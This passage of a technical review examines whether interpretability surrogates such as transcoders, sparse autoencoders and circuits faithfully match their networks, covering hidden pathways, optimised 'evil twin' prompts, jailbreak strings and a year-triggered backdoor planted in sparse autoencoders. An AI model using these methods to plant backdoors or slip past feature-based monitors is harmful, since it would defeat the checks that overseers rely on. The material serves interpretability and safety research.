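eₗ(p) = yₗ(p) − ŷₗ(p).

The method works as follows:

1. Run the original network on p and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the factors by which it rescales activations between layers.
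2. Calculate the error term for every layer and token.
3. Run the transcoders with the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors held fixed, and add the error term to each reconstruction.

The first layer now passes on the correct activations, so the next layer also receives the correct input, and so on up to the output. The match is exact even if the transcoders produce only zeros, because the error terms supply whatever is missing.

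The values recorded on p are wrong for a different prompt, p′. Even if p′ has the same number of tokens and a layer receives the correct input, the layer's output is wrong by eₗ(p′) − eₗ(p). If the two errors are unrelated and similar in size, this difference is about √2 times as large as the error with no correction. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away. The exact match on p is therefore no evidence about how well the transcoders work on other prompts.

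They perturbed both models to see whether the local model at least responds as the original does near p. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew substantially over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions.

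A different set of perturbation experiments tests particular explanations. When the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the prediction, so only the indirect effects are a real test. These experiments can also push activations outside their normal distribution. To change the output, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, although a feature's activation is never negative in an ordinary run.

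### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move a language model's activations from natural ones:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two kinds of input to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each activation from a small number of features.
- Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) learns which directions in the activations seem to carry a chosen variable, such as whether a noun is plural, and copies the values along those directions from another input.

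They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was greater than that between two sets of natural activations. The SAE result is the most relevant to replacement models, because an SAE is meant only to reproduce the activation it receives.

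Whether the divergence matters depends on how it affects later layers. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and a change v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for most claims about what the layer computes. They call divergence pernicious if it undermines a claim about the natural mechanism by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of that kind.

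Their example is a network that takes four activations and computes

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

It assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive, and otherwise to class B. Each class has two natural states. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds this to the class B states to turn them into class A:

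| State | Activations | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

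Both patches produce the intended answer, but in case 1 the answer depends entirely on u₃, which is inactive in every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the outputs would count both patches as evidence that the added vector works the same way as the network's own mechanism.

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that raises C's score. No natural state leads to class C unless the context value exceeds 1.25, but the patched state from case 1 leads to C whenever the value exceeds 0.75. A surrogate could therefore agree with its network in every context the tester tried, but the same patch could make them disagree in another.

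### The dormant-pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in 2023 that patching part of an activation can succeed through a dormant parallel pathway. In a made-up example with two activations, c and d, c is −1 or 1 on real inputs, depending on the variable of interest, but later layers ignore it. Later layers respond to d, but d is always 0 on real inputs.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input that gives (−1, 0) and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component from an input that gives (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The two inputs differ only in c, which has no effect on the output, but the patch also changes d, which does. The output therefore changes as if the diagonal direction carried the variable, although the network normally uses another route.

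In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases arise in practice, according to Liu and Chen. The construction shows only that an illusion is possible. To measure how common illusions are, we would need to know which successful patches used the wrong mechanism, which nobody knows for an ordinary network.

### Hidden pathways that researchers planted

Liu and Chen got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. In one of their two tasks, the model chooses "is" or "are" to follow a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses "he" or "she" after a sentence about someone such as a king.

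Each pathway starts with a detector,

a(x) = ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the normalised input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. They set b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any benchmark prompt. The detector therefore outputs 0 on all of those prompts, but can become active when a patch pushes the activations further.

The detectors were planted 24 at a time and connected in one of four ways. "Silent" pathways add new units that affect the output directly. "Hijack" pathways drive one existing neuron, and "distributed" pathways drive 64. "In-range" pathways drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

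After each patch, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and ran the model again. If a patch had produced the intended answer and the answer now changed, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success. This gave them an answer key for testing detection methods. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the ranges across the models and tasks:

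| Method | Silent, hijack and distributed | In-range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance at the patch | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Distance from natural activations in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later layers, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. Neither it nor nearest-neighbour distance was reliable when measured at the patched site. On the pronoun task, wrong-mechanism successes were closer to their nearest natural activation than genuine successes were, for every model and type of pathway.

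Two things probably explain why distance at the site doesn't reliably separate harmless divergences from pernicious ones. The distance includes movement that later layers ignore, so it can be large when the divergence is harmless. A hidden pathway can also change the answer after a small, ordinary-looking movement, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger one. In a separate test on a small synthetic network, thresholds that caught 90% of pernicious cases also flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless ones.

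The clamping method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), instead tests whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer.
2. Apply the patch and note the model's answer and its margin over the other one.
3. Run the patched model again, but force each later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
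4. Divide the lost margin by a typical natural margin.

A harmless change that later layers ignore scores 0. If clamping removes more than a typical margin, the score is above 1.

Clamping removes the kind of activity planted in silent, hijack and distributed pathways, so the high scores for these pathways are less impressive than they look. In-range pathways are the harder test, and clamping alone scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Projecting each later layer onto patterns from similar natural runs raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on most of these models, but the score for Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task was still at chance.

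Optimisation makes the problem worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, those pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task. DAS learns whatever patch produces the right answer, even one that uses a hidden pathway. Similarly, a disagreement search that can vary a circuit's corrupted input may find unusual activations instead of a mistake in the circuit, which is another reason to hold that input fixed.

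In the original models, without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches scored above 1. Liu and Chen also trained DAS while excluding the main directions in which activations vary. With one such direction excluded in Pythia-6.9B, none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. They suggest that the genuine signal extends over many directions, and cite Wu and colleagues' reply in support. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the verb task scored above 1, both when they excluded one direction (49 of 154) and when they excluded four (47 of 155).

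These results support the view that wrong-mechanism successes are uncommon under standard patching, but they aren't conclusive. With planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the three visible types but at most 2.6% for in-range ones. If natural hidden pathways are mostly in-range, this check would miss nearly all of them.

### Keeping the activations natural

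Researchers can train an intervention to stay closer to natural activations. Grant and colleagues use the Counterfactual Latent (CL) loss, which compares a patched activation ĥ with a target t. The target is the average of natural activations from inputs that really have the values the patch is meant to create. The loss is

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t),

where cos is the cosine similarity. On a small synthetic task, training DAS with this loss alone reduced the Earth Mover's Distance from 0.032 to 0.007 without reducing accuracy. It also improved accuracy on classes that DAS had not seen. In a language model, adding a small amount of the loss to ordinary DAS training reduced divergence while maintaining accuracy. But the loss reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive.

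Liu and Chen instead penalised unnatural activity in the layers after the patch. In GPT-2 small, at least 98.5% of DAS successes on the pronoun task had relied mainly on silent, hijack or distributed pathways. The penalty cut that share to under 5% and lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they prevented DAS from using the main natural directions, the penalty reduced the number of false successes, but at least 92% of those that remained still relied on planted pathways.

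A simpler precaution is to flag patches that move activations too far from natural ones. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes a software library for studying reward models that does this with Mahalanobis distance. The library labels a distant patch harmless if its effect on the reward is small and pernicious if the effect is large. This helps in deciding which patches to inspect, but the labels are unreliable because a patch can have a large effect through the network's normal mechanism, and a small effect may become large in another context. The flag also misses hidden pathways that activate close to natural activations.

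A tester can also move the patched activations back towards natural ones. Liu and Chen cite Luo and colleagues (2026), who trained a diffusion model on a language model's activations and used it to project altered activations back onto the manifold it had learned. A diffusion model can represent more complicated shapes than a box or a flat plane, but it still evaluates the activation at the patched site, so it does not show which pathway the later layers use.

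Projection can also remove a genuine effect. In the four-activation example, Grant and colleagues project the patched state from case 1 onto the line between the two natural class A states. It lands at (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where u₁, u₂ and u₃ are all 0, and the network answers B. They take this as confirmation that the patch worked only through a hidden pathway, but the patched state from case 2, which used the natural unit u₁, lands at the same point and also becomes B. The midpoint of two natural states may not be natural, so a projection needs a good model of the real activations.

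### When is the surrogate at fault?

A tester can check a circuit by keeping the clean input fixed and changing the corrupted one. If the circuit disagrees with its network for almost every closely matched corrupted input, it probably leaves out something that the network uses on that clean input. If it disagrees for only a few, the patched values are a more likely cause. The docstring circuit's worst cases seem to be partly of this second kind, since most of them shared one corrupted input. A disagreement caused by patched values still shows that components outside the circuit can affect the answer, but not that they do so when the network runs normally.

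A replacement model generates its own unnatural activations, so a disagreement is evidence against using it as a stand-in for the whole network. But the disagreement doesn't show that any one transcoder approximates its layer badly. The tester can check this by giving each transcoder the activations that the original network produces on the same input. If every error is small, the disagreement comes mainly from small errors building up across layers. A large error at one layer makes that layer a good place to look for something the transcoders failed to learn.

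Agreement needs the same scrutiny if the claim is that the surrogate is mechanistically faithful, because a patched circuit could match the network's answer through a hidden pathway. HPC might help with both problems if a tester ran the circuit, clamped the later neurons to their natural ranges, and checked whether the agreement or disagreement remained. Liu and Chen tested patches at one place in the network, but running a circuit usually overwrites many components at once. The method would therefore first need testing on circuits with planted pathways.

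## Do language models respond systematically to unnatural text?

Restricting the search for disagreements to realistic inputs makes most sense if the network's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is arbitrary, because a surrogate can then omit that behaviour without missing much worth knowing. But if the network responds consistently to unnatural text, that response is part of what it computes, and a surrogate that lacks it is incomplete. Researchers have studied this in language models by looking for unreadable text that affects a model in the same way as readable text.

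### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for unreadable prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model as a given readable one. If p* is the readable prompt, p the candidate and d an answer, they measure the difference in effect as

KL(p* ‖ p) = E[ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ],

where E is the average over answers that the model gives to p*. They estimated it from 100 answers. The first term doesn't depend on p, so the search only has to find the prompt that makes those 100 answers most probable.

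The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this divergence adds up over the whole answer. A value of 4.4 on a 100-token answer averages only 0.044 per token. The divergences between circuits and their networks, some of which were above 10, were each for a single token.

For comparison, GPT-4 saw the same answers and guessed the prompt behind them:

| Readable prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL of guess | KL of twin |
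|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |

The twin of the soil prompt is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". It matches the original much better than GPT-4's sensible question does, partly because KL divergence increases with any change in the style or length of the answers. GPT-4's question leaves out the number two, so the model would probably list more methods. The twin is also not entirely meaningless, because it still contains "aerate soil".

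Over 100 prompts, searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended with a closer match than that guess 92% of the time, while searches that started from arbitrary tokens did so only 54% of the time.

Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse. The penalised prompts were closer to the original than the unpenalised ones in only 30% of cases, although they were still closer than GPT-4's guesses in 81%. A good match can be readable, since the original prompt is fluent and has a divergence of zero, but the penalty seems to make good matches harder for the search to find. Restricting the search to tokens that occur in English text, which removed nearly half the vocabulary, did not clearly worsen the match, so the foreign characters in many twins are probably not essential.

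Melamed and colleagues then gave 100 twins made for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to other models. GPT-4 judged how well each response answered the original prompt. The share with the top rating was 75% for Gemini Pro, 62% for GPT-4 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71% for Vicuna-7B itself. These models are all old. Getting a good rating is also easier than matching the distribution of answers, since a model that responds only to the words "aerate soil" could still get one.

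### Which parts of a twin matter

The garbled tokens in a twin seem to contribute to its effect, along with any keywords that survive. Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and this generally changed the output more for twins than for the original prompts.

Their 2025 follow-up, cited earlier on detecting optimised prompts, suggests the opposite. Melamed and colleagues removed tokens instead of replacing them and found that one token usually had a very large effect and most had little. For an optimised version of "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website", removing the final punctuation changed the output by 3.68, removing "URL" changed it by 2.65, and removing any other token changed it by less than 0.8. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern. The two results may be compatible, because the first test covered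 only the opening tokens and the most influential token is often the last.

Shuffling the tokens weakened the effect of natural prompts more than that of their twins in nearly every pair for the Pythia models, but in only 25% of pairs for Mistral-7B. Twins for some models therefore work more like a bag of words than twins for others.

Unnatural text may also activate different pathways through the network than natural text does. Melamed and colleagues cite Kervadec and colleagues, who found that optimised prompts activated distinct pathways in two OPT models. In their own models, Melamed and colleagues set to zero the activations that best separated optimised prompts from natural ones. At most layers, this affected both kinds of prompt about equally, so those activations help identify optimised prompts, but optimised prompts do not especially depend on them. If some unnatural prompts do use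 separate pathways, a surrogate fitted only to natural text may not have learned them.

### Unnatural languages

An evil twin reproduces the effect of an instruction. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked whether garbled text can carry information that a model can use for other tasks. They shuffled the words of a passage and inserted exclamation marks, then changed tokens to make two small models more likely to recover the original when asked to translate the garbled text back. They gave the garbled passage to various models with a question in plain English.

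One set of passages contained invented facts, so that the models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 fairly easy maths problems. As a baseline, the models also saw the shuffled words with exclamation marks, before any optimisation. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: optimised | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: optimised |
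|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two used in the search | 93% | 48% | 90% | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 35% | 65% | 97% | 21% | 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% | 91% | 32% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

The last five models were not used in the search. On average, they answered 80% of the factual questions from the optimised text, compared with 54% from the shuffled words. Many of the facts were therefore easy to pick out from the words alone, but optimisation added something that other models could use. The maths problems depend more on how the words fit together, and on these the average score fell from 88% on the original text to 54%.

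Duan and colleagues also used garbled text for training. They shortened and garbled the instructions in 1,000 instruction-answer pairs but left the answers readable. A judge compared three models trained on this data with the same models trained on the readable instructions. The judge preferred the answers of the models trained on garbled instructions 49.8%, 47.1% and 52.2% of the time, where 50% means equal quality.

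This is less surprising than it sounds, because models learn a good deal from the answers alone. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training with either readable or garbled instructions, and 0.582 with blank ones. Llama-3-70B gives stronger evidence that models also learn from garbled instructions. It scored 0.760 with readable instructions, 0.748 with garbled ones and only 0.631 with blank ones.

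A further experiment tested whether models can learn a pattern in the garbling. Four models trained on garbled maths problems solved an average of 31.8% of new garbled problems, while the same models trained on the readable versions solved 20.6%. Training on some garbled problems would not have helped with others if the garbled texts had nothing in common.

However, much of this regularity may come from the model's ordinary processing of words that remain from the original passage. These words tended to influence the model more than the added tokens did, and performance was much worse when Duan and colleagues kept them out of the search. The model's internal representation of the garbled text also moved closer to that of the original as it processed the question, so the match depends partly on context. The garbled text might have a different effect with an unrelated question.

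Optimised strings have also made safety-trained models produce harmful output that their developers had trained them to refuse.

The experiments suggest that language models respond systematically to at least some unnatural text. They don't show that all such responses are systematic, because the researchers searched for strings with a particular effect instead of sampling unnatural text at random. Neither project tested a surrogate on its strings. A surrogate that reproduces how a network picks out keywords might match the network's output on garbled text, but one that relies on familiar phrases might not.

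### Readable prompts with irrelevant content

Unnatural text can be readable. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write fluent instructions about tone, ritual or persona that had nothing to do with the task, then selected those that most improved another model's accuracy. With the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, these prompts averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard, which optimises relevant prompts, and 60.1% for the best standard prompt. On three smaller models, the irrelevant prompts came within about a percentage point of the best alternative.

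The gain on the largest model may be partly an artefact. With standard prompts, it solved only 47% to 83% of the grade-school maths problems in one benchmark, which seems low for a model of its size. Some of its failures could come from badly formatted or unfinished answers, which an instruction about style might fix. But irrelevant prompts could also make models favour the first option in a multiple-choice question or return even numbers, which formatting is less likely to explain.

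Batorski and colleagues found that the effects of odd instructions depended heavily on the model and benchmark. This makes such instructions a difficult test for a surrogate, which could predict its network's responses to ordinary instructions well and still be wrong about an odd one. A limit on perplexity would not keep these prompts out of a search for disagreements.

### Small changes and sparse autoencoders

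Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as surrogates either by reading the features as a description of what the network represents, or by running the network with the SAE's reconstruction of an activation in place of the original. Unusual inputs can cause problems for both uses.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed a single token in a short text and compared the sparse autoencoder's most active features before and after. When they chose the token to cause the greatest change, only about 20% to 30% of those features stayed the same. Choosing the token to increase overlap with the features of an unrelated text could nearly double that overlap.

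The network's own activations seemed to change much less. Simple classifiers trained on the activations to detect a topic, such as whether a news headline was about business, missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the change. This evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues tested whether the topic was still detectable, not how far the activations had moved. The activations must have changed somewhat, since the SAE computes its features from them, but a small change can push some features below the activation threshold and others above it.

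A similar effect appeared without any optimisation. When another language model replaced one word with a synonym, between 66% and 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE. But none of the individual features Li and colleagues tracked switched on or off, so a monitor that tracks one strong feature may be more reliable than one that compares whole lists of active features. They expect transcoders to have the same weakness, but did not test them.

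### Strings that affect only one of the two models

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) studied the second use in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*. They inserted an SAE into each of six language models and tested whether strings optimised to elicit harmful output from one model also worked on another. Strings of one type had a median success rate of 55% on the original models they were made for. The median fell to 7.5% when strings made for an original model were tested on models with an SAE, and was 12.65% when strings made for a model with an SAE were tested on original models.

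Most of those transfers were between different language models, so the SAE was not the only difference. Strings also transferred poorly between two different original models, with a median of 8.75%. The results for Gemma-2 9B alone are more relevant to surrogates:

| Average number of active features | 11 | 36 | 68 | 138 | 310 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the original, tested with the SAE | 0.9% | 3.2% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 21.2% |
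| Made with the SAE, tested on the original | 26.0% | 18.1% | 28.8% | 35.8% | 43.8% |

An SAE with more active features can usually rebuild the activation more accurately, and with more active features, more of the strings that worked on the original network also worked on the version with the SAE. With very few, almost none did. Someone who tested those strings only on the sparsest version would have concluded that the network was much safer than it is.

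The imperfect transfer shows that the original and the copy respond differently to some optimised strings, but doesn't explain why. An SAE could remove the particular information a string depends on, or it could damage the model so much that it produces less coherent output in general.

### Behaviour planted in a surrogate

Inserting a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a model can greatly reduce its performance. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) inserted published SAEs into three models and tested them on programming problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of the problems by itself, but with an unmodified SAE inserted, it solved a median of only 20.1% across layers.

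One study mainly tested whether someone could plant behaviour in an SAE that the source network does not have. The researchers modified SAEs so that the models would add a harmless line printing "Hello World" to their code without being asked. The median success rate across layers was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The original models never added the line, with or without the unmodified SAEs.

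The usual quality scores did not reliably reveal the change. One of them measures how much of its ability to predict web text the model keeps when the SAE is inserted. At the layers tested, this score changed by at most 0.53 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, but fell by 1.1 to 16.3 points for Qwen. The SAE's features for a given activation did not change, so reading them would not have revealed the planted behaviour.

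Running the source network and the modified version on a few ordinary programming problems would expose this disagreement, though an average over web text can miss it. Finding it therefore doesn't require unnatural text.

A second version was meant to add the line when the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not when it gave 2023. This mostly failed. The median share of problems on which the model behaved as intended in both years was between 9% and 14%. But at one layer of Gemma, it was 98.6%, and the line never appeared with 2023. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would not have seen the line in that case, although prompts with either year are realistic. Ahlers and colleagues recommend varying details that should not affect the task, but they did not test this or any other defence. They also used only one harmless line and one training run per layer.

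### How much of this would occur in use?

People are unlikely to type an evil twin by accident, even if each prompt has an enormous number of them, because people don't choose tokens at random. Such strings therefore matter little for a claim about ordinary users unless someone enters them on purpose.

Filters should stop many of the garbled prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest rejecting high-perplexity text or paraphrasing prompts before they reach the model, but they don't measure how many twins either method would catch. The fluent prompts that Batorski and colleagues found would probably pass a perplexity filter. The risk is also limited because a string made for one model may have no effect on another, but a person with access to the source network can optimise a string for it directly.

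Ordinary input may be changing too. Language models that use tools read error logs, web-page code, data files and messages from other models, much of which would look strange coming from a person. It is still unclear how closely such text resembles optimised strings, because these experiments used prompts written or optimised for the purpose rather than text that tool-using models had read.

Surrogates may still be worth checking on longer, messier inputs. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the features active on 1,000 prompts before and after various changes. Adding context or putting the prompt inside a wrapper changed which features were active more than two kinds of local edit did. Tool-using models often receive requests surrounded by other material, so a surrogate tested only on short, isolated prompts may give quite different readings in use.

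## When does an off-manifold disagreement count against a surrogate?

Suppose a search finds a large disagreement on an input that no user or sensor would produce, and further checks rule out patched activations as the cause. Two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about whether this counts against the surrogate. The scope argument goes like this:

1. Researchers fit a surrogate to its network on a certain domain of inputs.
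2. They claim only that the two match on that domain.
3. A counterexample can refute a claim only if the claim covers it.
4. A disagreement outside the domain therefore refutes nothing.

The third premise is hard to dispute. A formula for how far a spring stretches under loads of up to 10 kilograms isn't wrong just because the spring snaps at 100. The second premise is weaker. People use surrogates to explain how a network works, to predict what it will do in new situations and to decide how to edit it, and all three uses rely on more than a match on the fitting data. Also, if nobody states the domain in advance, a defender of the surrogate can dismiss any counterexample as out of scope.

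The mechanism argument goes like this:

1. Two models that compute by the same steps give the same output on every input, realistic or not.
2. The surrogate and the network give different outputs on some unrealistic input, so they compute by different steps.
3. Models that compute by different steps may also disagree on realistic inputs that are too rare to appear in a test set.
4. The disagreement is therefore a reason to doubt the surrogate on realistic inputs.

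A surrogate can disagree with the network on unrealistic inputs even if it follows the same steps on real data. Its numbers could differ slightly from the network's, and the small errors could grow on extreme inputs. The two models could also differ only in a unit that is inactive on real data. An off-manifold disagreement therefore shows only that the models may disagree on realistic inputs too. How much doubt it justifies depends on how often realistic and unrealistic disagreements have the same cause.

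### A transcoder that memorises a data point

In Olah's absolute-value toy model, the cause of the mismatch is visible. The source network computes each output as

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

Each entry of an ordinary training input is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The repeated data point, p, has a 1 in its first three entries and 0 in the rest. The transcoder's memorising feature adds

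p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. The features that normally handle the first three entries rotated so that they no longer responded to p. The transcoder could then process p with one active feature instead of three. How strongly it memorised p depended on how often p recurred multiplied by how heavily training penalised active features.

Olah warns that a different mechanism may generalise differently, but doesn't report a test of this. A hand-built version shows how it could happen. Consider only inputs whose entries are zero or positive, and let the surrogate's first output be

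s₁(x) = ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2),

with the second and third outputs built in the same way. The first term is a rotated feature and the second is the memorising feature. This surrogate is exact at p, and also whenever at most one of the first three entries is non-zero. These are some values of the first output:

| First three entries | In the training distribution? | Network | Surrogate |
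|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes, often | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0, 0) | Yes, often | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Yes, but rarely | 0.5 | 0 |
| (2, 2, 2) | No | 2 | 4 |

The mechanism argument is right here. The training distribution never produces (2, 2, 2), but the features that cause the disagreement there also cause one at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which the distribution occasionally produces. If each entry is non-zero a tenth of the time, about 3% of ordinary inputs have at least two non-zero values among the first three entries, and the surrogate can be wrong on those. A trained transcoder would probably make smaller errors, because training penalises them.

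Olah repaired the transcoder by comparing Jacobians. A model's Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. At p, the network's first output depends only on the first input, while the transcoder's depends on all three, since all three activate the memorising feature. In the hand-built version, raising the second input from 1 to 1.1 leaves the network's first output at 1 but raises the surrogate's to 1.1. Olah added a penalty to the training objective,

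‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²,

and estimated it cheaply by comparing how the two models respond to small changes in random directions. The memorising feature disappeared, although some of the other features were still slightly rotated.

Random directions mostly lead off the data, so the penalty corrects disagreements just outside the data, and in this case that also corrected the mechanism. But Olah doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. If a feature is spread over 10 neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for other things those neurons help to represent. A good surrogate would leave out the nine small components, and so disagree slightly with its network in those directions. A transcoder can also match the Jacobian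 spuriously by learning barely active features with large weights, which change its Jacobian while adding little to its loss. Olah presents all of these results as preliminary.

### A skipped step and no disagreement

A surrogate can also have the wrong mechanism even if it agrees with the network everywhere on its domain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows this with the small Boolean network from the worked example at the start. The network's first layer compares the inputs in each pair, and its second layer combines the results.

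The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 valid inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was active. Eight first-layer features produced all the outputs by acting as a lookup table. Four each responded to one of the input patterns that make the expression true, and the other four detected that one of the pairs was equal. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer, was just as accurate and kept the two steps separate.

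The usual training objective favours this shortcut because it penalises a feature according to the combined size of everything the feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers incurs a penalty of √4 = 2, while four separate features, one per layer, would incur a total penalty of 4. An early feature that writes the final answer directly can therefore incur a smaller penalty than a chain of features that computes it in steps.

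Readers of the study disagreed with its authors about how much this matters. One reader, who saw faithfulness as a matter of generalising out of distribution, suggested testing non-binary inputs and expected the outputs to differ. The hand-built lookup table in the worked example does differ from the network on such inputs. One of the researchers liked the idea but thought that faithfulness required more, because two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, and so always give the same output, even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school. The reader replied that an unfaithful circuit was a concern only if it led to wrong predictions out of distribution.

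That standard is sensible for someone who will only run the network as it is. But people also use surrogates to decide what to change inside a network, and two models that agree on every input can respond differently to the same change. For example, cutting the connection between the Boolean network's two layers stops it from computing the answer, but the cross-layer transcoder wrongly implies that the cut would make no difference. A search over inputs cannot test what a claim about mechanism implies about interventions like this one.

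It is harder to tell which account is right in a real language model. The researchers studied how Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. With the per-layer transcoders, the prediction appeared to come from general features for lists of present-tense verbs and some memorisation, while with the cross-layer transcoder it appeared to come from memorisation alone. The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results favour the per-layer account, but nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be correct in this case.

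### When wider tests do not settle the question

If off-manifold disagreements reveal different mechanisms, testing more unusual inputs should help to choose between surrogates. In 2026, researchers tried this on a network small enough for them to list every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of two neurons each and had learned XOR from slightly noisy inputs. Several of its circuits gave the right answer on all four standard inputs. In some pairs of these, neither circuit contained all of the other's neurons and connections, so the researchers couldn't just choose the smallest version of one circuit.

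Adding noise to the inputs made every circuit start to disagree with the network, but the best ones did about equally well. Testing inputs far outside the training data, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), still did not separate the top two circuits.

The circuits differed more when the researchers trained the network almost without noise, but the tests ranked them inconsistently, with one circuit more robust to noise and another better on the distant inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network under certain kinds of noise. Training had only four points to fit, so the network's behaviour elsewhere was largely due to chance, and the circuits diverged from it in very different ways.

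The experiment used a tiny network, and the researchers call its lessons suggestive, but it still weakens the mechanism argument as a way of choosing a surrogate. If every candidate disagrees with the network somewhere, a disagreement doesn't show which candidate is best, and the ranking depends on which unrealistic inputs the tester picks. Off-manifold tests seem more informative in regions where training has shaped the network's behaviour.

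### What students learn from meaningless inputs

Language models respond consistently to some unnatural text. Work on distillation provides more direct evidence that behaviour on unrealistic inputs is related to behaviour on real ones. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, trained a small student network to copy a teacher without using any real images. A generator turned random numbers into images, and training alternated between two tasks:

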